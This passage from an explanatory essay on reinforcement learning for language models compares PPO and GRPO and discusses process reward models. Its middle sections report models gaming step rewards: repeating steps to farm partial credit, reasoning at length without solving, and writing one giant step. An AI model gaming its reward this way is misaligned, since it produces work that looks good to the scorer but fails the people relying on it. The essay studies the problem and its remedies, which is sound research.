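closeness ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of attempts in a batch, ν measures noise, and c is the closeness that an unlimited batch would reach. A critic usually lowers ν, but bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic also lowers c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.7 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. As the batch grows from 10 attempts to 10,000, PPO's closeness rises from 0.21 to 0.70 and GRPO's from 0.10 to 0.95. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 765 attempts per batch.

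The training runs broadly followed this pattern. In maths, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat it with batches of 1,024 or more. On long command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with the smaller batches, and the methods tied at 2,048. The command-line results come from one training run per setting, but they suggest that a critic mainly helps a model learn from fewer attempts.

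### Paying for each step

Developers can also reward individual steps directly. A process reward model scores each step of an answer, and some developers train it on how often continuations from that step succeed. Its score is then a value estimate, and using that score as the reward is like rewarding the agent for being at the Depot.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) identifies the expected problem, that a model can collect a high return by repeating unnecessary steps. If each repetition scores 0.8, ten of them add up to 8, while a correct final answer is worth only 1. The paper proposes two fixes. One caps the rewards so that most steps get 0 and only poor steps get a negative reward. The other uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward, as potential-based shaping uses differences in potential. Ten steps that each score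 0.8 then add no extra reward, because the differences between their scores are 0.

*Stop Summation* (2025) attributes the problem to adding up step scores and proposes judging an answer by its lowest-scoring step instead. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding another step that scores 0.9 raises the sum from 2.0 to 2.9 but leaves the minimum at 0.2, so padding no longer improves the answer's score. But leaving out the weak step would raise the minimum to 0.9, so the final answer still needs its own reward.

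*Stop Summation* reports that models also exploited step rewards in ways other than repetition. In one case, thinking steps scored much higher than others, and the model learned to think at length without solving the problem. In another, the training program subtracted a baseline for every step, which favoured answers with fewer steps, and the model ended up writing everything as one very long step. For example, if two answers each have a total reward of 0.5 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a two-step answer scores 0.3 after the subtraction and a five-step answer scores 0.

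The problem has persisted. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition and reasoning without solving among common failures. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models frequently try to "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. Its remedy is to subtract 0.3 from the reward when the scoring model detects a loop and the answer isn't exactly right. The penalty works only if the loop is detected, whereas rewarding the change in value from one step to the next removes the incentive to loop. The total reward also can't fall below 0, so the penalty has no effect on an answer with no partial credit.

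These models, like the agent that stayed on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, are poor evidence that a critic's estimates become preferences. A model trained on the same step scores with GRPO, which has no critic, would have the same incentive.

### What remains after training

The finished language model doesn't include a separate critic, so any lasting preference for an intermediate state, such as a habit of running tests that no longer help, must be in the policy's own weights. Training with GRPO, which uses no learned critic, could produce the same habit.

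Hou and colleagues rewarded a language model first for writing in a cute style, then in a melodramatic one, then in a classical one. After each change, the model quickly dropped the old style. It adapted more slowly when a running average of rewards replaced the critic, because the average still reflected the earlier rewards. Dropping the old style resembles extinction, except that the styles earned reward directly and weren't a means to it. Its weights were still being updated throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would have done with them frozen.

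A model without a critic may still represent value internally. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) examines models that learn by trial and error from rewards described in their prompts, with no change to their weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features, and compares those features with the TD errors of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. If a model uses signals like TD errors, it could respond to news of an empty Goal within one conversation, much as the policy with a memory of past rewards did.

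*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for similar signals while a model solves problems. The researchers estimated the value at each paragraph break by letting the model finish from there many times, then calculated the TD error from one break to the next. If the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7 over a paragraph, the error is +0.3 without discounting. They trained a probe to recover these errors from the model's activity, and describe a small set of "dopamine neurons" that encode them. Activity that correlates with the errors could merely reflect growing confidence in the answer, so researchers would have to alter the signal, as they did with the Sokoban plans, to find out whether it affects what the model writes.

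The comparisons of PPO and GRPO described here measure scores, which don't show what the models pursue. Researchers could test this more directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with PPO and one with GRPO, in an environment where running tests helps. They would then freeze both models, make the tests useless, say so in the prompt and count how often each model still ran them. An exact critic and a group average reinforce the same steps on average, so both copies might keep running the tests. A consistent difference between them would point to errors in the critic or to the different amounts of noise in training.
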